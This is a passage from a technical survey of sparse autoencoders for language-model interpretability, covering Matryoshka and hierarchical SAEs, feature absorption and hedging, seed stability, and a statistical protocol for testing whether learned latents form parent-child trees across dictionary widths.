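Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to keep general latents from disappearing. Training chooses several sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ within one dictionary and adds up a reconstruction error for each:

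$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_i} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ latents alone, and the last term helps revive latents that have stopped firing. BatchTopK enforces sparsity. The early latents have to work without the later ones, so if an early "female words" latent didn't fire on Lily because a later, specialized latent did, the error of the smaller reconstructions would rise. In the TinyStories model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents has one whose activations have a 0.98 correlation with those of the original "female words" latent. It also has separate latents for Lily and Sue.

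The main test in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* compares a Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka SAE has nested sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and both SAEs have 40 active latents per token.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first-letter features | 0.05 | 0.49 |
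| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 70% | 72% |

The absorption rate measures how often a first-letter latent fails to activate on a word that starts with its letter while a latent for specific tokens activates instead. The improvement is large for a loss of two percentage points in reconstruction, though training takes about 50% longer. This also shows that whether general latents disappear depends heavily on the training objective, since a dictionary trained on the same layer can keep them.

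The nested sizes make a latent's survival easy to follow because each of the first 2,048 latents is the same latent at every larger size. No matching is needed, so matching errors can't build up. In another Matryoshka SAE, with 36,864 latents, about 22 of the first 2,304 latents are active on each token, compared with about 32 in the full dictionary. This suggests that later latents mostly add to the early ones instead of replacing them.

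The nesting doesn't identify parents, though. A latent for Lily that comes after one for female words could be its child, but so could any later latent. Identifying the children still requires the same similarity tests. Cao and colleagues found that masked cosine identifies parent-child pairs less accurately than the tree they build into their own SAE. Decoder cosine would probably find few pairs, since later latents don't need to repeat the direction of a general latent that is already active.

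The finding about latents with several parents comes from the separately trained TinyStories SAEs. There is no corresponding count inside a Matryoshka SAE. Such a count would be useful, but it wouldn't settle the question for ordinary SAEs, because the larger reconstructions also influence how a Matryoshka SAE's early latents train. Its first 2,048 latents therefore differ from the dictionary that an independent SAE of that width would learn.

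### Feature families and the spanning tree

Work on text embeddings seems to offer more direct support for hierarchy. *Sparse Autoencoders for Dense Text Embeddings Reveal Hierarchical Feature Sub-Structure* (Ye, O'Neill and colleagues, 2024) describes "feature families", groups of related latents within one SAE. A family has a broad parent that fires often and narrower children that fire less. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a longer paper by the same four researchers, gives the full method, using embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts.

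The method counts how often pairs of latents fire on the same abstract, divides by how often each latent fires, and drops weak links. It then builds a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest set of links without loops. Each remaining link points from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often. A family is all the latents reachable from one with no parent.

The spanning tree removes any loops in the data, so the absence of loops in a family is not evidence that the data had none. But a latent can still have more than one parent, because one that fires less often than two of its neighbours in the spanning tree has both as parents. If a connected group has $N$ latents, of which $R$ are roots (latents with no parent), the spanning tree has $N-1$ links for $N-R$ children, which leaves $R-1$ extra parents. A group with one root is therefore a proper tree by construction,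 while a group with several roots must contain children with more than one parent.

The coloured shapes show how much this hides. Suppose one dictionary had all 15 latents, and each link's weight was the share of the narrower latent's inputs on which both latents fire. The spanning tree would keep 14 of the 18 links between combinations and their colours or shapes. With the six colours and shapes as roots, five combinations would keep both parents, and four would lose one only because a tree can't contain loops.

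The researchers partly allow for this by removing the parents and rebuilding the spanning tree, three times in all, which reveals more families that overlap with the earlier ones. This would not restore the lost links in the coloured-shapes example, because the nine combinations never fire together, so removing the colours and shapes would leave no links. But the overlapping families in the real data suggest that one tree doesn't contain all the relations.

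The better evidence for hierarchy comes from counts of how often latents fire together. In the astrophysics SAEs, the median family's children fire with their parent 7 to 12 times as often as with one another, so they are mostly alternatives. In the machine learning SAEs the ratio is only 1.2 to 3.5, and in the widest one children fire together almost as often as they fire with the parent. The tree description therefore fits astrophysics much better. In both fields it covers only part of each SAE, since between 23% and 41% of latents belong to a family that meets the researchers' standard for interpretability.

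### Comparing direct and stepwise ancestry

The same paper has what seems to be the only published comparison of direct and stepwise matching across SAE widths. The three SAEs have 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 latents. For each latent in the narrowest, the researchers found its descendants in the widest both by matching the two SAEs directly and by going through the middle one. Both methods use nearest-neighbour matching, so both produce a forest. If the splits were clean, both methods would find the same descendants.

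For some latents, the two sets of descendants overlap perfectly, but nearly all of these latents have three descendants or fewer. For the rest, the overlap is generally between 0 and 0.6. If overlap is the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union, and the two sets are equally large, then an overlap of 0.6 means that a quarter of each set is missing from the other, and an overlap of 0.33 means that half is. So the membership of most larger families depends on whether the matching goes through the middle SAE, even though each pair of SAEs on its own gives a perfect forest.

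This is fairly strong evidence against a single stable tree in these SAEs, but the number of active latents per abstract also rises with width, from 16 in the narrowest SAE to 32 in the middle one and 64 in the widest. The researchers attribute much of the mismatch to this difference. When they kept 16 active latents at all three widths, more than 1,100 of the narrowest SAE's 3,072 latents had near copies in both wider SAEs, with cosines above 0.95. That number fell sharply when more latents were active. Nearest-neighbour matching also creates arbitrary links, which would rarely agree between the two routes. A fairer test would fix the number of active latents and leave out poor matches.

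Public SAEs for larger models would allow this test, but no one appears to have published a stepwise lineage study on them. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the report on Google's collection, lists feature splitting among the open problems it could help with. Leask and colleagues used only one step of the series. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, covers four widths between 16,000 and a million latents at three layers of Gemma 2 2B. Absorption gets worse at the larger widths, so general latents would probably stop firing on some of their inputs as width increases.

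*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that the Gemma 3 SAEs in the newer Gemma Scope 2 collection are trained with a Matryoshka term. Comparing the collection's SAEs of 16,000 and 262,000 latents would show how lineages behave when training encourages general latents to persist. The results could differ considerably from those for the original Gemma Scope.

Researchers have also traced latents across training checkpoints and layers. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows them through seven training checkpoints of two Pythia models, with a separate SAE for each checkpoint and layer. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) matches latents in successive layers by activation correlation. At a cutoff of 0.95, more than half of them appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers. In both kinds of sequence, the activations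 change as well as the dictionary, so a broken lineage can reflect a real change in the model. In a width series the activations stay the same, so any break has to come from the SAEs or the matching.

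## Separating real relations from artefacts of training

The sparsity penalty, a shortage of latents, the random seed and the matching score can all add or remove edges in the match graph for reasons unrelated to how the model organises its features. Some of these effects make the graph look more like a tree and others less, so each needs its own check.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

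Suppose an SAE has one latent for words that start with "s" and another for the word "short". Both are active on "short", and only the general one is active on other s-words. The SAE can reconstruct "short" with one active latent instead of two if the specific latent adds both directions and the general latent stays inactive. When the general feature is present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one, this absorption lowers the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25, with perfect reconstruction in both cases. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned the absorbed solution. When the features occurred independently, it learned them separately.

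They also prove that every step towards absorption pays. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the perpendicular unit directions of the general and the specific feature, and let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The general latent has encoder weights $u_1 - \delta u_2$ and decoder direction $u_1$. The specific latent has encoder weights $u_2$ and decoder direction $u_2 + \delta u_1$. When both features are present, the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is exact:

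$$(1-\delta)\,u_1 + (u_2 + \delta u_1) = u_1 + u_2$$

If both features are present with probability $p_{11}$ and the general one alone with probability $p_{10}$, the activations add up to an average of

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. The proof leaves out the length of the decoder directions, which many SAEs include in the penalty. With that factor, the penalty for an input with both features is $(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls steadily, from 2 at $\delta=0$ to 1.41 at $\delta=1$.

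Absorption in the narrower SAE lowers activation coverage and can hide a true parent. Suppose the narrower SAE's "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", "shop" and other common words that have their own latents, and a wider SAE has a latent for words that start with "sh". If the absorbed words make up 40% of the "sh" latent's inputs, its coverage is only 0.6, although all of its inputs start with "s". A cutoff of 0.7 would remove the edge between the two latents.

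Partial absorption has the opposite problem, because coverage counts a weak activation as a full match and so misses the absorption. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary a little, the general feature's latent often still fired alongside the specific one, but with an activation of 0.22 instead of 1.

### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using a task with known answers, naming the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with a few worked examples and recorded its activations on the word in question. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the letter from the activations, and compared it with the best-matching latent in each Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 or 65,000 latents. None of the SAEs did as well as the probes. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have first-letter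 latents that were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with a high L0, these latents tended to miss fewer words but were wrong more often when they fired.

The researchers' main case comes from layer 3, in an SAE with an L0 of 59. One latent detects words starting with "s" fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (1 would mean no misses and no false alarms). It doesn't fire on "short", but a latent for that word does. Removing the "short" latent's contribution sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Removing it no longer had much effect when they first deleted the part of its direction that lies along the "s" probe. So the "short" latent carries the first-letter information.

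In the idealised version of this case, the absorbing latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the general direction. The real "short" latent has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly and so contributes a similar amount along the probe direction. A match graph based on decoder cosine would miss this relation at any usual cutoff, and one based on coverage would miss it too.

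To measure how common absorption is, they looked for words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main first-letter latents. They counted absorption if the latent with the largest effect on the answer pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction and had a clearly larger effect than any other latent. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and conclude that changing the width or sparsity isn't enough to remove it. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed content or the general latent fires weakly.

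A match graph can account for absorption by adjusting how it measures coverage. An input counts as covered if the parent fires, or if another latent in the parent's SAE contributes about as much along the parent's direction as the parent normally does. For "short", the other latent has a fifth of the cosine but five times the activation, so the ratio is about 1 and the word counts as covered. If the adjustment restores many edges, absorption had been hiding parents.

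### When one latent replaces a whole family

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean replacing several child latents with one latent for their shared direction. Its theory gives the point at which this replacement lowers the loss. Each child feature has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is common to the family, $r_i$ is specific to the child and $\alpha$ scales $r_i$. The vectors $v$ and $r_i$ all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. If $k$ children are present at once and each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss, the two options compare as follows.

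| | Active latents | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per child | $k$ | 0 | $\lambda k$ |
| One latent for the family | 1 | $\alpha^2 k$ | $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$ |

The family latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is 0.5 for two children and 0.33 for four. When only one child is present at a time, as with days of the week, the family latent never gives a lower sparsity penalty than separate latents. A dictionary that contains such a latent must have it for another reason, such as too little room for a separate latent for each child.

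The formula includes the penalty for an active latent but not the SAE's width. Two SAEs trained with different sparsity settings can therefore fall on opposite sides of the boundary, so one has a latent for the family and the other has a latent for each child. If the second is also wider, the difference looks like a split caused by width.

Zhang and colleagues first compared the boundary with direct calculations of both costs on artificial data. The boundary was within 15% in all 30 settings, though this mainly confirms the algebra. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and they switched at about the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had 16 children per family, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own parts.

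For a real model, they used public SAEs for Pythia-160m and families of nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For each family, they measured how much better the SAE's decoder directions match the family as a whole than its individual members. The theory implies a smaller gap in families with a higher boundary. Across 50 families, the rank correlation between gap and boundary height, controlling for family size, was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They then applied the same method, unchanged, to new families and found correlations of −0.61 and −0.91.

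Their randomised-sibling control replaces each family's children with children from other families, keeping the family's size where possible. None of the 500 shuffles produced correlations as strong as the real ones, which gives a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with that many shuffles. So the result depends on which words are grouped together, as it should if it reflects a hierarchy. One can apply the same control to a match graph by swapping children between parents and checking that the scores fall.

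The evidence that these SAEs follow the boundary is less secure. Zhang and colleagues' preregistered measure gave a correlation of +0.41, although they had required −0.6 or lower, and they traced much of this to family size. They developed the new measure afterwards, with a different version for each layer. At layer 11, the layer-6 version does no better on real families than on shuffled ones (p = 0.108). The shuffles also don't match the words for frequency. Adding a family's shared direction to the activations raised the model's score for the category by the same median amount as adding a child's direction, so the experiment doesn't single out a parent latent. These results all come from SAEs of one width, so they support the control more than any claim about splitting.

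### Hedging and false second parents

A narrow SAE has a different problem, because it lacks latents for many features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that it mixes pieces of the missing features into the latents it has. They trained an SAE with a single latent on a general feature and a specific one, with the same frequencies as in the absorption example (25% and 5%). The latent should represent only the general feature, but it also contained the specific one, at about a quarter of the strength.

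A short calculation gives nearly the same number. The best single direction for reconstruction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix of average products between the two features' activations:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

The latent's second component is 0.24 times its first. Including some of the missing feature makes the reconstruction slightly worse when that feature is absent but improves it by more when the feature is present. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because the latent fires on the same inputs either way, though a strong enough penalty can prevent hedging when features are merely correlated. When features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of the missing one.

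| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Gets worse in | Wider SAEs | Narrower SAEs |
| Needs | A general and a specific feature | Any correlation |
| Main effect on the match graph | Hides parents under coverage | Adds parents under a low decoder cutoff |

Comparing a narrow SAE with a wide one therefore compares a dictionary with more hedging to one with more absorption.

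Hedging creates a false second parent when two narrow latents both contain a piece of the same missing feature. A wider SAE then has a latent for that feature, whose direction partly matches both narrow latents. In the toy example the cosine is about 0.23, so a cutoff of 0.7 would exclude the edge. But the cosine would rise to 0.65 if the specific feature were present on three quarters of the general feature's inputs. False parents of this kind should be uncommon at the GPT-2 cutoff of 0.7 and more common at the Gemma cutoff of 0.4.

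The share of the child that its parents explain helps separate real relations from artefacts. If two otherwise perpendicular parents each have a cosine of 0.4 with the child only because both contain a piece of it, together they explain about 28% of its squared length. The parents of a true composition, like "blue square", would explain close to 100%. Coverage also helps, because a latent that is only loosely correlated with the child is inactive on many of the inputs that activate the child.

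To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy as a control. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose some of what the new latents now represent. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, they found much more of this loss at widths of 4,096 and below, but some remained even at 65,536. The GPT-2 step from 768 to 1,536 latents, which has the most detailed published counts, is in the range where hedging was strong in Gemma.

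In one case they added a single latent, which came to represent CSS stylesheets in web pages. Of the old latents, the one that lost the largest component along this direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute mostly used to link stylesheets. The overlap came from hedging, but the two latents really are related, since stylesheets are one of several things that "rel" can link. Losing a shared component after retraining therefore doesn't prove that an edge was false, because the edge also has to fail on coverage.

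### The number of active latents

Too few active latents can cause the same mixing even when the dictionary has room for every feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with five latents on artificial data with five features, two of them present on average. With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, an SAE that started at the correct solution moved away from it during training. One feature was correlated with the other four, and each of the latents for those four took on part of it.

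Training favours this because it lowers the loss. In a larger example with 50 features and a correct L0 of 11, an SAE restricted to five active latents had an error of 2.73, while the true features under the same restriction had an error of 4.88. Setting L0 too low affected every latent, whereas many latents were still correct when it was too high.

A comparison between widths should therefore hold L0 fixed, or the sparsity setting may account for some of the edges. Even a fixed L0 isn't entirely neutral, because a wider dictionary covers more features and may need more active latents to represent them, so it is safer to repeat the comparison at several values of L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the average cosine between decoder directions to choose these values. In their artificial data, this average was lowest near the correct L0, because latents that mix the same features point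 in more similar directions.

### How much the random seed changes

Retraining an SAE with a different seed changes some of its latents. The number depends heavily on the SAE, as these figures for equal widths show.

| Model and activations | Width | Type of SAE | Rule for a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | One figure for the series | ReLU | Decoder cosine above 0.7 | 94% |
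| GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | TopK | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 | About 75% |
| Pythia-160M, feedforward layer | 32,768 | TopK | Encoder and decoder agree, both at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, feedforward layer | 131,000 | TopK | Encoder and decoder agree, both at least 0.7 | 30% |

The 94% comes from Leask and colleagues, and the two lowest figures come from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. In that study, Paulo and Belrose paired latents twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were high enough.

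This stricter rule explains some of the difference, but probably not most of it. Replacing the one-to-one pairing with nearest neighbours hardly changed the result, and latents whose two pairings disagreed mostly had low cosines anyway. In the second row of the table, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* uses nearly the same rule as Leask and colleagues on a GPT-2 residual stream, but with TopK SAEs, and the share is already down to about 75%.

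The overlap between seeds depends on both the type of SAE and its width. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty on the activations than for TopK SAEs. On Pythia, the overlap fell as they added latents or let more of them fire, and rose with longer training. The model's effect is less clear, because the Llama SAE is also wider. Absorption is probably not the main cause of low overlap, since letting more latents fire tends to reduce absorption but lowered the overlap.

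Applying several matching rules to the same pair of SAEs tests the effect of the rule separately. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average highest cosine, the share of latents whose highest cosine exceeds 0.7, and the stricter share on which encoder and decoder agree. It uses absolute cosines, so two latents with opposite directions count as similar. A test for parents should keep the sign, because such latents move the reconstruction in opposite directions.

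Differences between seeds are also far from random. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* compares 96 SAEs and finds that many latents recur in nearly every run, a smaller, unstable group recurs in almost none, and relatively few fall in between. The unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often respond to punctuation or word fragments. Removing them has little effect on the reconstruction, even when the researchers remove four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

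Together, though, the unstable latents in different runs occupy much the same part of activation space, so two SAEs may represent the same content with different sets of directions. A latent in a wider SAE can therefore lack a match without representing anything new. A check for this has to compare the latent with combinations of only a few latents from the narrower SAE, preferably ones that fire on the same inputs. Testing whether it lies in the span of the whole narrower dictionary doesn't help, because a few hundred latents already span most of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small.

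Public SAEs don't always allow an equal-width comparison. Paulo and Belrose report that Google's interpretability team used one random seed for the whole Gemma Scope collection. The shared seed may make its SAEs agree more than independent ones would, so a study of Gemma needs at least one newly trained SAE per width.

### Latents that cover unrelated children

Coverage also produces false parents. Cao and colleagues found two, the latent that fires on 20% of tokens and the latent for words about time, which covers one for political parties through weak activations. Several plausible filters fail to remove one or both.

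A common filter compares how often the parent fires on the child's inputs with how often it fires overall. A parent that fires on 20% of all tokens and on all of the child's inputs has a ratio of five, which just meets the fivefold requirement that Peng and colleagues use. Shifting the parent's activations to different tokens doesn't expose a spurious edge either, since the parent's coverage of the child would fall from 100% to about 20% and the edge would look real. Replacing the child with a random latent of similar frequency works better, because this parent also covers most such latents and the edge therefore fails the test.

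That replacement wouldn't catch the time latent, which covers only some unrelated latents. Ignoring weak activations would catch it, but would also remove true parents in cases of partial absorption, where a general latent fires weakly next to a specific one. The strength of the parent's activation therefore can't separate the time latent from these true parents.

The reconstruction condition can separate real relations from artefacts of training because it requires the parent's decoder direction to align with a linear probe for the child's concept. The time latent aligned well with the probes for two children about specific times, but much less with the probe for the child about political parties. The latent that fires on 20% of tokens aligned poorly with the probes for all ten children tested.

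They then tested 100 parents from ordinary TopK SAEs for GPT-2, pairing each with its 20 best-covered children. A pair passed if the parent and child were both among the five latents whose directions best matched the child's probe. Pairs with higher coverage passed more often, so coverage is informative but not enough on its own.

Alignment isn't enough either. The probe for a "Monday" latent matched a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" more closely than it matched the latent for time. Cao and colleagues argue that coverage ensures a parent is general enough and alignment ensures it is related to the child.

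Decoder cosine and encoder weights take less compute than the probe, but neither is a good substitute for it within a single dictionary. In a TopK SAE, the decoder directions of pairs with perfect coverage had an average absolute cosine of only 0.06, so a cosine cutoff would reject nearly all of these pairs, whether or not the relation was real. The child's encoder weights don't help because training makes them nearly perpendicular to the parent's decoder direction, which keeps the two latents from reconstructing the same content twice. Decoder cosine is more useful between dictionaries of different widths, because the two SAEs never reconstruct an input together and so training doesn't discourage their latents from reconstructing the same content.

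### A control protocol

These checks fit into one procedure for a pair of widths.

1. Train at least two SAEs with different seeds at each width, using the same type of SAE, the same training text and the same L0. Repeat the comparison at one or two other values of L0.
2. Build three match graphs with the same score and cutoff: narrow to narrow, wide to wide, and narrow to wide. Count unmatched latents and shared children in each.
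3. For every edge, replace the child with random latents that fire about as often. Keep the edge only if the real child scores higher than nearly all of them.
4. Choose the scores and cutoffs on one sample of text and test the edges on another.
5. For the shared children that remain, check for absorption and hedging, and apply the reconstruction condition to each parent.

The equal-width graphs are the baseline. Suppose 12% of matched latents have several parents in the narrow-to-wide graph, compared with 3% between the two narrow SAEs and 5% between the two wide ones. A change in width can't explain the 5%, so at most 7 percentage points are evidence against a tree. The same reasoning applies to unmatched latents. Their baseline is low for GPT-2, but in the SAE on Llama 3 8B, 70% of latents have no match at equal width under the strict rule. For SAEs like that one, even a large unmatched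 share would be weak evidence of new content.

With more than two seeds, a study could instead keep only latents that reappear in every run. This removes most of the seed noise but also many rare latents, which are expected at the fine end of a tree. Reporting the counts with and without this filter would show how much it changes them.

The replacements in step 3 should be real latents. Random vectors are too easy a comparison for decoder cosine, because in 768 dimensions their cosines are typically about 0.04 and almost never come near 0.4, let alone 0.7. Real latents tend to be more similar to one another, so they give a more realistic baseline for how similar unrelated pairs are.

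Held-out text matters most for rare latents. If a child fires on only 20 tokens in the sample and the parent fires on all of them, the true share of the child's tokens that the parent covers could still be as low as 86% at 95% confidence. With 300 tokens, the lower limit is 99%. A wide SAE has many such rare latents, and a search through thousands of possible parents will find some that cover all 20 tokens by chance.

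If the study also tests effects on the model's output, it needn't run that test on every pair. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* suggests first screening pairs by the error at the SAE's own layer.

Step 5 is necessary because the equal-width baseline doesn't remove every artefact. Two narrow SAEs may both mix the same missing feature into their latents, but neither has a separate latent for that feature, so comparing them produces no false shared child. The false child appears only when a wider SAE has that separate latent. Shared children therefore count against a tree only if they exceed the baseline and their parents also pass these last checks. None of the width comparisons described so far reports a count of shared children alongside such a baseline.

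## Dictionaries that allow one parent and dictionaries that allow several

Several newer methods learn relations between latents during training, or build a graph for a whole dictionary afterwards, and some report how many parents each latent has. Two of these methods allow each latent only one parent, so they can show how well a tree works but not whether latents need more than one parent. It also matters whether parent and child come from dictionaries of different widths, as in feature splitting, or from the same dictionary.

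### A forest across four widths

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, treat feature splitting as evidence of a hierarchy in the language model and build that hierarchy into training. Their hierarchical SAE (HSAE) consists of four SAEs with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, trained together on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Each latent can have at most one parent, which must be in the next narrower SAE.

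Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the assignments stay fixed while the SAEs' weights change. Besides the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, the loss has a term for each parent $p$ with children $C(p)$:

$$\Big\lVert f_p(x)\,d_p - \sum_{c \in C(p)} f_c(x)\,d_c \Big\rVert_2^2$$

This term has a weight of 0.01 and pulls the parent's contribution towards the sum of its children's. Training also replaces a parent's contribution with that sum at random 5% of the time, which encourages the two to be interchangeable. Every 5,000 steps, the second stage matches each latent to the latent in the next narrower SAE with the most similar encoder weights, which becomes its parent. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent.

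The design therefore fixes both main measures of a tree, regardless of the activations. No latent has several parents, and about 20% have none. The informative results concern how well the assigned pairs behave. Luo and colleagues compare them with pairs from separately trained SAEs, assigned by the same rule.

| | HSAE | Separately trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Parent active when the child is | 76.9% | 66.2% |
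| Child active when the parent is | 43.2% | 34.3% |
| Mismatch between parents and children | 21.3 | 36.1 |
| Variance of the activations explained | 71.3% | 71.4% |

The mismatch is the difference between the parents' actual activity and a prediction that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is. It falls by about 40%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. Absorption at the largest width halves, from 0.156 to 0.078.

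Part of this gain follows directly from the loss, which rewards agreement between parents and children. The mismatch rises to 29.7 without the parent-child term and to about 22.2 without the random swaps. Even with both, the parent in the average pair is inactive on 23% of the inputs that activate the child, while a strict hierarchy requires 0%. On layer 18 of Qwen3 4B, the figure is 65%, compared with 69% for separately trained SAEs.

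Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a child latent can be active when its parent isn't. They say it is unclear whether the remaining misalignments come from their method or from activations that aren't hierarchical. They also accept that a fixed number of levels may not suit every concept. Forcing every latent to have a parent raised the mismatch from 21.3 to 24.0, which they take as a reason to leave some latents out. This is fairly weak evidence, because dropping the worst matches would improve the average even if every latent had a true parent.

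In the coloured-shapes example, the parent-child term is 1 on every blue square whether each combination is a child of its colour or of its shape. The resulting forests are equally good, but HSAE would still have to produce one of them.

### A tree inside one dictionary

Tree SAE, by Cao and colleagues, puts parents and children in a single dictionary. The main version has 24,576 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, divided into two or four ordered groups. With four groups, the sizes are 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752. Each latent either has one parent, which can be in any earlier group, or is attached directly to an imaginary root.

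A gate sets a child's activation to zero unless its parent is active, which guarantees perfect activation coverage. Unrelated features can also have perfect coverage, so training adds a Matryoshka-style loss that requires the earlier groups to reconstruct the activations without the later groups.

Cao and colleagues explain the effect with one parent and one child whose decoder directions are nearly perpendicular. Let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be the cosines of these directions with the child concept's true direction. On inputs with that concept, the ordinary loss and the Tree SAE loss are roughly

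$$L_{\text{ordinary}} \approx 1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2, \qquad L_{\text{tree}} \approx 2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2$$

An irrelevant parent ($S_p = 0$, $S_c = 1$) gives an ordinary loss of zero, so changing the parent can't reduce that loss. The tree loss is 1 in that case and falls as the parent aligns more closely with the child's concept. It is lowest when the parent represents the concept without the child, though a parent with many different children can't do this for all of them.

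The tree also changes during training. Every 3,000 to 10,000 steps, the method moves latents that haven't fired for ten million tokens to parents with a large accumulated loss per child. Halfway through training, it attaches the remaining dead latents to the root, where they can fire freely. These moves depend on where error remains rather than on similarity between the latents, and a moved latent learns what to represent after it has its new position.

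A much larger share of pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in TopK, Matryoshka or Matching Pursuit SAEs when the test required parent and child to be among the five latents closest to the child's probe. Matching Pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time, each to reduce the error left by the previous ones. Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and reconstructed the activations better. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so most of them behave like alternatives.

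Cao and colleagues report many dead latents "due to the rigid structure". They doubt that better allocation would solve the problem and suggest a softer gate instead. The problem seems to vary in severity, since in one four-group run reallocation brought the share of dead latents close to zero, compared with 8% in the third group without it. Some pairs in the finished trees also fail the reconstruction condition.

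In a later run of Tree SAE on Gemma 2 2B, Shen and colleagues allowed 50 active latents per token, 34 in the first group and 16 across the other three. After the gate suppressed latents whose parent was inactive, an average of 40.8 remained. Latents in the first group have no parent, so the gate probably suppressed about nine of the 16 later ones. Many latents would evidently fire without their assigned parent, but this doesn't show whether they need a second parent, a different one or none.

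### How whole sets of parents compete

Shen and colleagues allow each latent to have zero to three parents. Their adaptive graph SAE (AG-SAE) consists of SAEs with the same four widths as HSAE, and each reconstructs the activations separately. A latent's parents can come from any of the four SAEs, including its own or a wider one.

The main idea is to judge a set of parents as a whole instead of one edge at a time. For each latent, the method retrieves 24 candidates and searches every set of up to three from a pool of 12, which makes 298 possible sets. The score of a set $P$ for child $c$ is

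$$S(c,P) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f_c(x)\,d_c - \sum_{p \in P} f_p(x)\,d_p \rVert_2^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f_c(x)\,d_c \rVert_2^2\big]}$$

where both averages run over inputs that activate the child. The empty set scores zero. A set stays in the competition only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. All its members are active together on at least 40% of the child's inputs.
2. Its score exceeds a threshold based on control sets of random or wrong parents.
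3. Adding the child to the parents reduces the error in reconstructing the activations.
4. Its score is at least 0.001 higher than that of every smaller set it contains and every other set of the same size.

The method then goes through the scores from highest to lowest, giving each latent its best remaining set of parents unless that would create a loop. A pair of parents can therefore be chosen over a single parent, but only if the pair has passed all four conditions and explains the child better than either of its members alone.

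Further training then uses the graph, with extra loss terms that strengthen the chosen relations and help move content back towards the parents when a child has absorbed it. New latents can capture what the reconstruction still misses when a child and its parents are active. After each round, the method chooses every parent set again from the revised dictionaries. The main run on Gemma used five rounds.

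Shen and colleagues first tried AG-SAE on artificial data with 24 features: eight with no parent, eight with one and eight with two. A child could be present only when all its parents were.

| | Features found | No parent | One parent | Two parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| HSAE | 23 of 24 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Tree SAE | 10 of 24 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

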